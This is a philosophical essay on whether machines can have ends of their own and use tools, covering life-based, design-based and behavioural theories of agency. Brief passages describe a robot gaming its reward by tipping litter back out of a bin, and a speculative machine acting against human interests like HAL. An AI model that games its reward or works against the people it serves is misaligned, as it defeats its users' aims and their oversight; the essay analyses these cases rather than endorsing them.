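One objection is that nobody can see how an AI system reaches its results, and another is that the same instruction can give different results each time. Holtgrave answers that photographers master cameras without knowing all the physics inside them, and that artists have often deliberately used chance. Both answers seem fair. He admits it is speculative to claim that people can learn to handle AI as well as the painter handles the robot, but says it is also speculative to deny it.

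A bigger problem with the argument is that practical knowledge may make it unnecessary to mention a second agent without showing that there isn't one. Suppose the painter hires a human assistant instead, and over the years learns exactly how to instruct him, so that he always paints what the painter had in mind. The assistant is still using the brush. Holtgrave comes close to this case when he concedes that a labourer on a building site can be both an agent and a tool. He replies that if the building work failed, it would be implausible to put the failure down to the managers' not knowing how to use the labourer. But this reply doesn't apply to the assistant, because he never fails.

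### What machines are and what they should be

People often confuse the claim that machines are only instruments with the recommendation to keep them that way. In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) compares views of AI as a competitor, a collaborator and a tool, and defends the third, with a human "at the helm". Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on it, and that machines are currently not capable of this. But the essay also describes AI as a tool that "should remain firmly under human control". The word "currently" leaves open the possibility that machines might one day become agents, and keeping them under human control could still be a good recommendation if they did.

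Bryson separates the two questions at the start by asking both which metaphor for robots is accurate and which is appropriate. She recommends that people build, market and legally treat robots as slaves, by which she means servants that people own. She worries that people will spend on robots the time and attention they owe each other, and that companies will use machines to avoid responsibility. For example, when a train skips its stop at an unstaffed station, nobody is there to apologise and arrange a taxi to the airport.

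She also says that robot builders have a duty to make robots that their owners owe nothing to. A robot should have a mass-produced body and a backed-up memory, so that nobody would hesitate to save a person from a fire instead of the robot. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson argues more generally that deciding AI's place in society requires normative reasoning, because societies construct both their machines and their ethics. The builders' duty has a point only if they could also make robots that people would owe something to. But the duty concerns what people owe to robots, and a robot might have ends of its own without anyone owing it anything.

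| Author | What machines are | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Polanyi | Instruments of whoever relies on them | No recommendation: the claim is about what a machine is |
| Bryson | Property whose goals all come from people | Build, sell and legally treat robots as servants |
| Schlienger | Extensions of human thinking | Stop blaming AI for what people do with it |
| Popa | In advanced cases, minimal agents with people's goals | Trace responsibility to the people behind the goals |
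| Holtgrave | Possibly agents of a weak kind, but better described as tools | Drop the talk of agency once they know how to use AI |
| Margaryan | Tools, since they currently lack what agency requires | Keep AI under human control |

Even if we should treat machines as instruments, it doesn't follow that they only carry out other people's purposes. Slave owners treated people as instruments, but those people had purposes of their own. If machines can have their own purposes too, the recommendation to treat them as instruments may even need more defence, since following it could mean suppressing those purposes or taking care never to build a machine that has any.

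### Tools that are also companions

Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, criticises principles of robotics associated with the EPSRC, a British research funding council. The principles call robots "multi-use tools" in one place and "just tools" in another. Prescott finds the first description easy to accept, but says the second denies that robots could also belong to any other category. He thinks the drafters turned a fact about most current robots into a claim about what robots must be.

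Prescott's example of another category is the companion. A tool is an object that serves a function, whereas a companion is someone, usually a person or an animal, with whom one can have a reciprocal relationship and an emotional bond. Developers are trying to build robots that give lonely people emotional support, and he sees no reason in principle why a robot couldn't be both a tool and a companion. He also thinks we don't know that emotions and intelligence belong only to living things. If people are convinced that robots are just tools, they might fail to notice one that could suffer.

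A defender can accept much of this. A companion robot may keep somebody company only because its manufacturer built it to, in which case company is one more assigned purpose. Prescott himself distinguishes what robots are from how people see them, so an owner's affection is not evidence that the robot returns it. The defender also needn't generalise from existing robots, because the claim is that anything people build, however clever, will get its purposes from people. This is a better defence than generalising, but it depends heavily on what it means to get a purpose from somebody.

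### Behaviour that nobody chose

Suppose engineers want a robot to keep a floor clean, so they train it by awarding a point for each piece of litter it puts in a bin. The robot learns to fill the bin, tip it out and fill it again. Nobody specified or wants this behaviour.

People gave the robot this end in the sense that they wrote the scoring rule and ran the training, but putting the litter back on the floor is nobody's end. If getting an end from people only means that something people did caused it, then every machine's ends come from people. But that sense is too weak to show that people do the using, since the engineers aren't using the bin when the robot tips it out.

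The defender can reply that nobody is using the bin. When a burst pipe floods a kitchen, neither the pipe nor the plumber uses the water to flood it. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that a person always does the using. The defender also needs a reason to class the robot with the pipe, since the robot, unlike the pipe, handles the bin in a way that reliably earns points.

Popa deals with similar cases in reply to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that learning machines would do things that nobody could fairly be blamed for. In one case, a robot toy learns to run around the flat and injures a child. Popa answers that the toy was meant to entertain, that running around was part of this, and that it broke another norm, safety, which its designers should have built in. This seems right about who should fix the toy. But anything a machine does will count as either a success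 or a failure by its designers' standards, so we can't use those standards to work out whose end the behaviour serves. Parents who pay for piano lessons may count it as a failure when their daughter skips them to play football, but football is still her end.

The example of the daughter also raises a problem for the word "indirectly". Many children exist because their parents chose to have them, and parents and teachers do a lot to determine how a child acquires her intelligence, often with definite goals in mind. If that made the child's goals those of her parents and teachers, then a pupil writing an essay would not be using her pencil.

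A possible answer, from Bryson's slides for the *Ethics panel* at the AI conference IJCAI, is that our authorship of robots is "fundamentally different" from our relationship to humans and other evolved systems. Popa similarly says that a living thing's goals come from nature and nurture, and an AI system's from programming and training. This distinction has some merit, because parents start with a baby who already gets hungry and bored, while engineers choose both what their robot starts with and what it learns from.

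But this is a difference in how much the makers decide, and it doesn't seem to be what makes the daughter a user. Suppose her parents had chosen all her genes so that she would love the piano. She would still be playing because she wanted to, and she would still be using the piano. So an end can be one's own even if somebody else put it there on purpose, and the third premise is false as it stands.

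The defender will probably say that the daughter differs from the robot because things matter to her and nothing matters to it. That may well be true, but the argument is then no longer about where the ends came from.

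## The view that only living things have purposes of their own

If things matter to the daughter at the piano but not to the robot with the litter bin, one proposed reason is that she is alive. A living thing has to keep doing things to go on existing, and several philosophers and biologists have argued that purposes of one's own originate in this need. This answer has an advantage over the argument about designers because it depends on how a thing keeps itself going, not on who made it. It would still apply to a daughter whose parents had chosen all her genes, since she would still have to eat to stay alive.

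### Kant's watch

The second half of Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790) is about teleology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains as the appeal to ends, purposes or goals. In section 65, Kant compares an organism with a watch. The parts of a watch serve one another, as when the spring drives the wheels and the wheels move the hands. But no wheel produces another wheel, and a watch doesn't replace its missing parts, repair itself or make other watches. Its parts come from a watchmaker, who is not part of the watch.

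The parts of an organism both serve and produce one another. Kant's example is a tree, which grows its leaves but also depends on them, so stripping it repeatedly will kill it.

This contrast holds for the watches of Kant's time, but perhaps not for every possible machine. *Animals and Machines*, a history of how people have compared the two, notes that the theologian William Paley raised the idea of a self-reproducing watch in 1802. Such a watch would pass one of Kant's tests, and the contrast itself doesn't rule out a machine that passes the rest.

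Kant also did not claim that trees really have purposes. In *Critique of Judgment* §§75-77, he sharply distinguishes the claim that only a cause with intentions could produce certain natural things from the claim that human minds can't make sense of them in any other way, and he defends the second. So he left later writers a good description of how organisms are organised, but they had to find their own argument that an organism has ends.

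### Jonas and the torpedo

Hans Jonas argued for this view in "Cybernetics and Purpose", a chapter of *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), where he attacked a 1943 paper that counted self-guiding devices as purposeful. A torpedo that steers toward the noise of a ship's engine has something like a sense organ and something like muscles, and it corrects its course when the ship turns. Jonas held that the torpedo serves the navy's purpose and has none of its own. An animal, he thought, also has needs, which connect its sensing to its movement.

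He traced need to metabolism. An animal constantly loses the matter it is made of and has to replace it from outside, so it must act to keep existing. A torpedo can lie on a rack for ten years and remain the same torpedo, but a hare that did nothing would soon die.

The difference between hares and torpedoes is real, but it does not yet show that the hare has a purpose. A river has to flow to remain a river, but that isn't why it flows. Jonas needs a reason to think that the hare eats in order to live, and not just that eating keeps it alive.

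### How a cell could have a standard of its own

Later biologists tried to supply that reason by describing self-maintaining systems in more detail. The activity of such a system produces and preserves the system itself. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who worked out the idea in the 1970s, called these systems autopoietic.

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) explains how an organism differs from a river or a candle flame. A flame and an organism both last only while energy flows through them, but an organism uses some of that energy to build constraints, which are structures that channel its chemistry, and these constraints build one another. In a living cell, metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition, which the cell maintains by pumping substances across a membrane.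 The membrane and its pumps are made of the same fats and folded proteins. Metabolism, folding and pumping therefore each depend on the other two, as the parts of Kant's tree depend on one another.

The argument is roughly that a cell has ends because its processes are precarious, meaning that each would run down if the others stopped. The cell therefore survives in some conditions and not in others, and how it works determines which, without anyone having to decide. So its acts can succeed or fail by a standard it has just by being the kind of thing it is. Sugar is good for a bacterium because of what the bacterium needs, and would be even if no people had ever existed.

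In "Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency" (2005), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that self-production alone separates only life from death. A cell either is producing itself or isn't, which leaves no room for things to go better or worse. He therefore added the requirement of adaptivity, which means that the system must register when it is drifting toward the limit of what it can survive and act to change direction. A bacterium does this when it swims toward food before it starves, but a flickering candle flame does not.

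With adaptivity added, the theory gives a fairly good reason to say that a bacterium has an end and a river does not. But the bacterium has an end only in a very minimal sense, since Jaeger holds that natural agency, his name for what every organism has, requires no cognition or intention. Things matter in a fuller sense to the daughter at the piano, because she can be disappointed. Someone who thinks that having an end of one's own requires feeling will say that the theory explains what is good for a bacterium but doesn't show that anything matters to it. A houseplant also needs water, but many people would hesitate to say that it minds going without it.

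### Jaeger's organisms and algorithms

Jaeger uses the theory to argue that AI systems are not agents in the biological sense and won't become agents by getting larger. He lists three differences between organisms and algorithms.

| | Organisms | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Self-manufacture | Produce themselves, and so set their own goals | Get their instructions, objective, data and computing environment from outside |
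| Embodiment | "Hardware" and "software" produce each other | Run on computers that keep software as separate from hardware as possible |
| Kind of world | A "large" one, where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading | A "small" one, where everything is explicit and well defined |

His example of the second difference is the reading of genes. A cell's genes code for the enzymes that read the genes, as if a computer's program also built the computer. The genes don't code for the last step, in which the enzymes fold into shape, because that depends on the state of the whole cell. A program on a laptop, by contrast, can be moved to another laptop and run the same way.

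The third difference is harder to apply to machines that work outside a laboratory. An AI agent that checks a year's invoices will find missing dates and smudged totals, and may have to work out what the bookkeeper would want done about them. Jaeger would reply that the agent still receives these only as data in a predetermined format, so its world is small however messy the invoices are. He may be right, but then it's hard to think of anything a program could do that would count as evidence of a large world.

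The first difference matters most to the question of ends, and it combines two claims. One is that an algorithm's goals come from outside, but the case of the daughter shows that this alone doesn't settle whose goals they are. The other is that an algorithm doesn't produce or maintain itself. The case of the daughter doesn't count against this second claim, which seems true of any program that people now run.

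Jaeger considers whether a program could be written that maintains itself. He grants that researchers have long known how to produce self-reproducing patterns in simple simulated worlds, and that some programs can rewrite their own rules. But he thinks it extremely unlikely that a simulation of a living system would be alive, partly because some mathematical arguments imply that any such simulation must leave something out. There is also a simpler reason for doubt. If a biologist simulates a cell on her laptop and the cell's membrane bursts, nothing happens to the laptop. Whether the simulation continues depends on the battery and on her, and neither depends on the membrane.

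### Broken robots and dead ones

Well before the theory reached its present form, Paul Ziff argued in the journal *Analysis* in January 1959 that robots could not have feelings. He reasoned that only living things can literally have feelings, and that a robot is a mechanism, not an organism, so it can break down but cannot die. He meant this as a point about what words mean. On his view, "the robot feels tired" makes no more sense than the same remark about a stone. Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, points out that the argument doesn't depend on the state of technology, so better robots would not refute it.

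Ziff's second argument was that a robot will do whatever its maker likes. An engineer could build one that acts exhausted after lifting a feather. Ziff concluded that there are no psychological truths about robots, only about the people who make them.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart replied three months later in a two-page note, *Professor Ziff on robots*. The step in Ziff's argument that most needs defending is the one from being a robot to not being alive. If Genesis were literally true, God would have made Adam out of dust and Eve out of a rib, so both would have been artefacts and still alive.

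Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, attacks the same step. He reports a version of the argument that Ziff put to him in conversation. If something in the garden looks and grows like a flower but turns out to contain gears and tiny furnaces, we call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant, so structure, not behaviour, decides whether a thing is alive. Putnam answers with two androids that have the same psychology and were programmed to the same extent, one made of metal parts and the other of something soft like protoplasm. By Ziff's test, the soft one might be living and conscious while the other is only a machine. Putnam finds it hard to believe that the word "alive" forces anyone to say this. He suggests that structure matters so much with plants because they don't do much, and that how a thing organises its behaviour should count for more when it acts like a person.

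Putnam also points out that it is only a contingent fact that people are not artefacts. If we discovered that superintelligent creators had built us and foreseen every word we say, we would have to conclude, by Ziff's kind of reasoning, that we had never been conscious. Putnam thinks that no argument on either side settles whether such a robot is conscious, and that the question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". The decision, in his view, is whether to treat robots as members of our linguistic community, and he would prefer to include them.

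Defenders of the self-maintenance theory have a partial answer to Putnam. An engineer can open up a system and find out whether it produces its own parts, regardless of how soft those parts are. But inspecting the system will not show whether producing its own parts is necessary or sufficient for having ends. On that question, Putnam may be right that people will have to decide how far to extend the idea.

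### From feelings to purposes

Ziff was mainly concerned with feelings, but Long (2010), in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, extends the argument to purposive action and bases it on how we explain behaviour. When a trapped fly struggles, we take it to be trying to get free, because we know that flies move about, look for food and avoid capture. If a battery-powered beetle made the same movements, we would not think it was trying to do anything. A welding robot might "try" a joint repeatedly because the panel is misplaced, but any frustrated intention belongs to the people running the production line.

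Long was writing partly against Jay Rosenberg, who agreed with him about needs but not about life. Rosenberg had discussed ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by turning the client's own words into questions. He thought ELIZA's inability to care was a bigger problem than its lack of understanding, and that it couldn't care because computers did not yet have needs or purposes. He suggested that a machine might one day show self-interest by acting against the interests of people, like the computer HAL in the film *2001*. Long replies that HAL broke down under conflicting instructions. He also imagines a robot servant that becomes rude and refuses to tend bar, and observes that a fault in its program would explain this as well as resentment would. Long seems right that disobedience alone is poor evidence that a machine has purposes of its own, since a car that won't start also fails to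 do what its owner wants.

William Lycan raised more difficult cases. Harry is an android who behaves exactly as a talented American adult would. Lycan grants that Harry's purposes come from engineers but sees no reason why their origin should matter. Long replies that the designers remain the source of whatever purposes Harry's behaviour reflects. Hubert is a human being whom scientists assemble from synthesised cells. He is as artificial as Harry, but Long accepts that Hubert's agency would be his own, provided his cells form an organism that grows and develops in the ordinary way.

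Long's answer about Hubert weakens his answer about Harry. He writes that who creates a subject, and by what means, "does very much matter", but scientists created Hubert for their own purposes and Long doesn't count that against Hubert. The only difference between the two that can matter is that Hubert is alive. So Long would do better to drop the point about designers and rely entirely on what being alive involves.

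### The robot that goes back to its charger

When a cleaning robot's battery falls to 15 per cent, the robot stops sweeping and drives to its charger, going around any chair in the way. It seems to have a need and to act on it. Long discusses robots of this kind and says that the machine's smooth running "is our concern, not its concern".

The self-maintenance theory gives a reason to agree with him. If the robot fails to reach the charger, it stops in the hallway, and somebody can plug it in a month later and find it just as it was, whereas a hare that didn't eat for a month would be dead. The robot's activity doesn't produce its motor, wheels or battery, so those parts don't depend on that activity the way the hare's muscles depend on its eating.

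An engineer could add a fuse that destroys the robot's processor if the robot isn't on the charger by midnight. The robot would then have to act to go on existing, as Jonas requires. But it would be odd to think the fuse had given it a purpose of its own, because the danger comes from an added part and the robot still doesn't produce or maintain any part of itself. So the risk of ceasing to exist isn't enough, and the theory also needs the condition about processes that produce one another.

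Now suppose a different robot runs a weather station that nobody visits. Its joints wear out and its insulation cracks. It melts down scrap to make new parts, using a furnace and a press that it also has to rebuild as they wear out. It keeps track of the wear and spends more time on repairs when it is falling behind. If it falls too far behind, it can't make the parts it needs to keep the furnace and press running, and within a year it breaks down permanently.

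This robot passes Kant's tests, except that it doesn't make other robots. It has to act to keep existing, and it monitors how close it is to failing, as Di Paolo requires. It's hard to see how a defender of the theory could deny that it repairs its joints for an end of its own. If so, when it repairs them with a screwdriver, it uses the screwdriver in the same full sense as a carpenter would. Measuring the wind would still be an assigned end. But if the weather service dropped scrap metal only in return for readings, the robot would be in roughly the position of the apprentice, who serves the master's end for a reason of their own.

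Long might still object, because his features of life come from biology textbooks and include cells and DNA. But his reasons for thinking that life matters are about needs, injury and death. The robot at the weather station has something like all three, and it isn't clear what cells would add, unless feeling requires them.

### Machines with something at stake

Some researchers have used the theory to guide the design of machines. In "Enactive Artificial Intelligence" (2009), Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argued that giving an AI a body with sensors and motors would not be enough for it to have goals of its own. They proposed two design principles. The system must generate its own identity, so that what counts as the system depends on its own activity, and it must regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a limit on what it can survive. The cleaning robot fails the first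 and only appears to meet the second, since an engineer chose the 15 per cent limit.

In "Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines" (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect damage to its own body. The robot's task would be to keep its internal condition within the range it needs to continue functioning. Biologists call this kind of regulation homeostasis. Man and Damasio hoped that such a machine would have something equivalent to feelings, which would give it a reason to care what happened to it.

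In 2022 Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven described a small step in this direction, a neural network that sorts pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. The pictures it receives can raise or lower the rate at which its artificial neurons learn, so recognising them correctly helps preserve its ability to learn. It adapted better than an ordinary network when the researchers kept changing which label went with which picture, and its advantage was greatest when they changed the labels fastest. This is a useful result about learning, but as an example of having something at stake, the network resembles the fuse. The researchers decided which pictures would do harm, and they could restore a damaged network from a copy.

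Other groups have worked on bodies. Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported in 2021 that small clusters of frog cells they had cut into shape swept loose cells into piles, and that some piles grew into new swimming clusters. These clusters are roughly the soft artefacts of Putnam's example. They are also plainly alive, so they fit Jaeger's prediction that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory.

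In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues reported robots that grow by absorbing other robots' parts, which are motorised bars with magnets at the ends. One robot, a tetrahedron, picked up an extra bar, used it like a walking stick and went downhill about two thirds faster. These robots can add bars and replace damaged ones, but people manufacture the bars. Animals also depend on ready-made supplies. People, for example, can't make their own vitamin C. The difference is still very large, because a person's body makes nearly everything else it contains, while the tetrahedron makes none of its parts.

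So the parts of artificial self-maintenance exist separately, and the frog cells were already maintaining themselves when the researchers got them. Most defenders of the theory can accept a future machine that combines the parts. Jaeger confines his argument to systems built on present principles, and Long says we presumably can't yet know whether life must be based on carbon. If someone built the robot at the weather station, these defenders could call it alive. They could then keep the claim that only living things have purposes of their own, but it would no longer mean that machines can't have them.

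### Salmon, hunger strikers and mathematicians

Organisms often act in ways that kill them. A Pacific salmon, for example, swims upriver, spawns and dies. This would be hard to explain if all of the salmon's own purposes came from the need to keep itself going. Jaeger deals with such cases through inclusive fitness, which counts the survival of an organism's offspring and relatives as well as its own. He also holds that organisms pass their organisation on to their offspring, so a defender could say that the line of salmon maintains itself, rather than the single fish.

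But this reply changes the theory. The argument about the cell depended on what would happen to the cell itself, not its descendants, if it stopped working. A mule has no descendants, yet it surely eats for its own sake. So the defender seems to need two sources of ends, the animal's survival and the survival of its lineage, and must explain why ends from both count as the animal's own.

Human cases are a bigger problem for the theory. A hunger striker refuses food for a political cause, and may have no relatives who stand to gain. Yet his purpose is as much his own as anyone's is. Jaeger mentions suicide as a curious exception, and says that overcoming the instinct to survive takes considerable effort. It no doubt does, but the effort is evidence that the hunger striker's purpose and the instinct are different things.

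A mathematician who spends eleven years on a conjecture about prime numbers defies no instinct, but her work has no obvious connection with staying alive. A defender can say that evolution made people curious because curiosity helped them survive. That would explain how she came to be interested, but the origin of her interest is not her reason for acting on it, as with the daughter at the piano.

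Di Paolo and others have given a more interesting answer, which is that habits maintain themselves as bodies do. Working on primes strengthens the skills and interests that lead a mathematician back to them, and those skills and interests would fade if she gave it up. So being a mathematician is a way of life that she has to keep up, and it gives her standards by which a day's work goes well or badly. This is plausible as a description of mathematicians, but if a self-sustaining habit is enough to give something a purpose of its own, then something without a metabolism might have one. A candidate would be a learning program that became more likely to return to a certain kind of problem each time it worked on one, though hardly anybody would want to say that it had a way of life.

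The defender can also reply that only something that can lose its existence can care about anything, and that other interests grow out of this, so the view never required every end to be about survival. Long similarly says that organisms develop curiosity and concern from the kind of life they lead. Lycan's third case challenges this reply. Henrietta has a disease of the nervous system. Surgeons replace her neurons with microchips one at a time, and then much of the rest of her, until no living tissue remains. She behaves as she always did and keeps her poetic gifts.

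Long isn't sure what to say about the middle stage, when an artificial brain controls Henrietta's living body. But he thinks the machine at the end would only be voicing outdated information about her motives, and could have no real interest in food, friends or affection. This is persuasive about food, which the machine no longer needs, but much less so about friends or affection. If Henrietta had been halfway through a poem when the operations began, and the machine finished it, crossed out a weak line and tried again, its interest in getting the line right would not be outdated in the way a request for lunch would be.

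## The view that a machine uses whatever it selects and applies toward a goal

According to one view of use, a system has a goal if it acts as goal-seeking things do, and it uses a thing if it selects that thing because it can help reach the goal and then applies it. An observer can see that the machine that replaced Henrietta is working toward something when it crosses out a weak line and tries another, without knowing whether the machine is alive or who built it. By this standard, a welding arm that chooses a torch to suit the joint uses the torch, whether or not anything matters to the arm.

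People already judge animals in much the same way. Nobody could ask the crow Aigaios what he wanted with the ball, but his switch to a thinner stick is enough for us to say that he used the stick. The hard part is explaining what counts as acting like a goal-seeker without also counting every falling stone.

### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow made an influential attempt at this in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which Jonas attacked. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

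Rosenblueth and colleagues study an object from the outside, through what affects it and what it does to its surroundings. They call its behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague. Negative feedback gives them a more precise criterion. In negative feedback, the remaining distance from the goal is used to correct the movement, as when a torpedo steers by the sound of a ship. They count the torpedo as intrinsically purposeful. They exclude a clock because its hands aren't moving toward any final condition, even though its designer had a purpose, and a gun because someone can fire it at random, even though it can also serve a purpose.

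They compare this with a person lifting a glass of water. She chooses to bring the glass to her mouth but doesn't choose which muscles to contract. In patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. A machine that follows a light can fail in the same way if it overcorrects each time it misses.

Their classification also covers weapons. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be, so it predicts one path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target must also predict the stone's path, and using a sling or a bow requires prediction of a still higher order. On this account, a stone-thrower differs from a pouncing cat in making a further prediction, and nothing in the account restricts such predictions to living things.

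### Stopped clocks and marbles

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definition covers too much. He pointed out that even a perfectly still object shows "behavior" if other things are moving around it. Similarly, a clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January seems to have had a purpose, because it has reached a definite correlation in time with another event. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained that there was hardly anything in the original paper to which Taylor did not "emphatically object".

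Requiring feedback rules out the clock, since midnight doesn't correct its hands. It doesn't clearly rule out a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom whichever way it is pushed. Bedau notes in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the marble has both of the traditional signs of a goal-directed system. It can reach the same state by different routes, and it corrects for disturbances.

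The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that independent variables govern the system. Bedau replies with a pendulum that hangs from a balloon. Air pressure raises and lowers the balloon, which slightly changes the pull of gravity on the pendulum, so there are two independent variables, but the pendulum still isn't trying to hang straight. If the definition requires two independent forces that restore the system, a steel pendulum above a magnet meets it. Bedau concludes that these definitions fail because they describe goals without reference to value.

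The 1943 definition may also cover too little. Suppose a woman searches her house for a key that fell down a drain last week. No signals from the key guide her, but she is still looking for it. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry made a similar point in 1918 about someone hunting for a pin that may not be there. These cases suggest that a goal depends on something about the searcher and needn't be an object in the world.

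Perry also thought that something could correct errors without having means and ends. An animal that tries one thing after another has a lasting drive that determines what counts as success, and it keeps the actions that work and drops the others. Perry would count the actions it keeps as means, because the animal has selected them for their suitability. This is closer to use than feedback alone, since a thermostat can correct errors without selecting anything.

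### The intentional stance

From the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when treating something as a goal-seeker helps to predict what it will do. He did not look for a mechanism that all goal-seeking things share.

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the *physical stance*, one works from the laws of physics and what the thing consists of. In the *design stance*, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, and so can predict without opening an alarm clock that it will ring at seven. In the *intentional stance*, one works out what goals and beliefs the thing ought to have and expects it to act rationally on them. A person playing against a chess computer usually can't work through its circuits or program, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen.

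We can take the intentional stance toward anything, but it is more useful in some cases than in others. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds nothing to what we already expect. The same is true of the marble, since we can predict its path better from gravity and the shape of the bowl than from a wish to be at the bottom. The intentional stance therefore gives us a reason to exclude the marble without adding a condition about variables.

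*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's cases: a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Saying that a stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is on the borderline, because the mechanical description, "if it's too cold, start heating", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the room near the set temperature". The paper's game-playing computer is AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Its policy network, which proposes moves, plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be mostly a long list of numbers, and so much longer than "it wants to win at Go".

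Dennett argued that this does not make goals a mere convenience for whoever is doing the predicting. A being that could calculate the path of every particle would never need the intentional stance, so perhaps nothing would have goals for that being. Dennett answered that it would be missing a real pattern. If a man phones his wife to say he is bringing wine home, an ordinary listener can predict that a car will arrive with a bottle in it. The being that calculates particles would be amazed that anybody could get this right from so little information. The shortcut works for the man and not for the marble because of a difference between the two.

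### Comparing two kinds of prediction

Orseau and colleagues turn this idea into a calculation. They describe a system in two ways. A *device* model maps inputs to outputs. An *agent* model assigns the system a goal and predicts what it would do to reach it, allowing for some mistakes. They then compute how probable the system's actual actions are under each kind of model.

Call these probabilities, or likelihoods, $M_d$ for the device models and $M_g$ for the agent models. Each is a weighted average over many models of that kind. If an observer starts by thinking an agent and a device equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

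$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Suppose the device models gave the observed actions a probability of 0.001 and the agent models gave them 0.02. Both numbers are small because any particular long series of actions is improbable, but only their ratio affects the comparison. If the observer initially considered a device and an agent equally likely, the probability of an agent is now 0.02 / 0.021, or about 0.95. If the observer initially gave an agent only a one in ten chance, it is about 0.69.

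Orseau and colleagues tried this on a yellow triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device models, the triangle's move depends on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. There are 24 combinations of these and four possible moves, so there are about 10¹⁴ possible rules, even before allowing for mistakes. In the agent models, the triangle heads for one of the balloons.

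| What the triangle did | Probability that it was an agent |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | almost 0 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 0.999 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have done | almost 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | almost 0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | almost 1, if the agent models allow switching |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

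The calculation favours treating the wall-follower as a device, even though it is tempting to say that it wants to avoid walls. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts its path more simply than that desire does. The slow trip to the blue balloon shows that a goal-seeker needn't be efficient.

The results in the last two rows depend heavily on the models. When the agent models could not change goals, they did much worse than the device models on the triangle that switched, though a person who turns back for a forgotten umbrella still has goals. The calculation assumes that one of the two kinds of model is right, so it gives the random triangle a 92 per cent probability of being a device even though neither kind explains it well.

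### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a causal criterion. Roughly, agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their way of choosing actions) if those actions influenced the world differently. This criterion depends on what a system would do in circumstances that may never arise, while Orseau and colleagues judge a system by what it has done.

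Two robots both turn left at a junction and reach a charger. Somebody then moves the charger to the right and gives each robot a chance to learn about the change. If one now turns right and the other keeps turning left, the first seems to have been turning left because of where that led, even though the two could have behaved identically before the move. Kenton and colleagues use these ideas to derive an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data.

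The criterion also suggests a test for use. If a system uses a stick because of what the stick does, it should stop choosing the stick when a bend makes it useless, and prefer another object that works. A machine that reaches for whatever is in slot four would keep reaching for the bent stick if it were in that slot.

But the answer depends on how much of a system's history one includes. Suppose an electrician connects a thermostat to a cooler by mistake. The thermostat will keep turning the cooler on when the room is cold, so by itself it fails the test. If the electrician had known that the appliance cooled the room, she would have wired the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that produced it passes. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) contrasts its own approach, which doesn't consider how a system was created, with an agent-discovery algorithm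 that does.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that such choices are unavoidable. It holds that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a reference frame, as does each property that earlier writers thought essential to agency. It concludes that a basic science of agency has to include the frame.

Orseau and colleagues call their probability that a system is an agent subjective, because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and starting assumptions. If device models can be any program, however slow, one of them could contain a goal and a general planner. Any agent could then count as a device, though the description would be longer. An observer who penalises slow programs may reach a different answer from one who doesn't.

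Agency could be real even if it depends on the frame of reference. A cup on a train is at rest relative to the table and moving at 200 km/h relative to the track, and both descriptions are true. But physics has rules for converting one speed to the other, and nobody has comparable rules for agency, so a defender of the behavioural view has to say why one frame is appropriate for a given question. If the question is whether a thermostat uses a boiler, counting the electrician as part of the thermostat seems wrong, because everyone agrees that electricians use things.

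### A robot fetches a stick

Tee, Cheong and colleagues (2022) note in *A framework for tool cognition in robots without prior tool learning* that people can often recognise an object they have never seen before as a possible tool and use it at once. They wanted robots to do this without practising with tools or watching others use them, and began by looking for a category of tools that people can use without learning.

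In *Teaching Robots to Improvise (Using Tools)*, Ganesh Gowrishankar, one of the researchers, describes a robot that had to pick up a bucket blocked by obstacles it could neither move nor jump over. The robot looked around, found a cleaning stick, and used it to get the bucket. *Robot Olivia's lessons in tool mastery*, from A*STAR, the Singapore research agency where some of the team worked, also describes the study.

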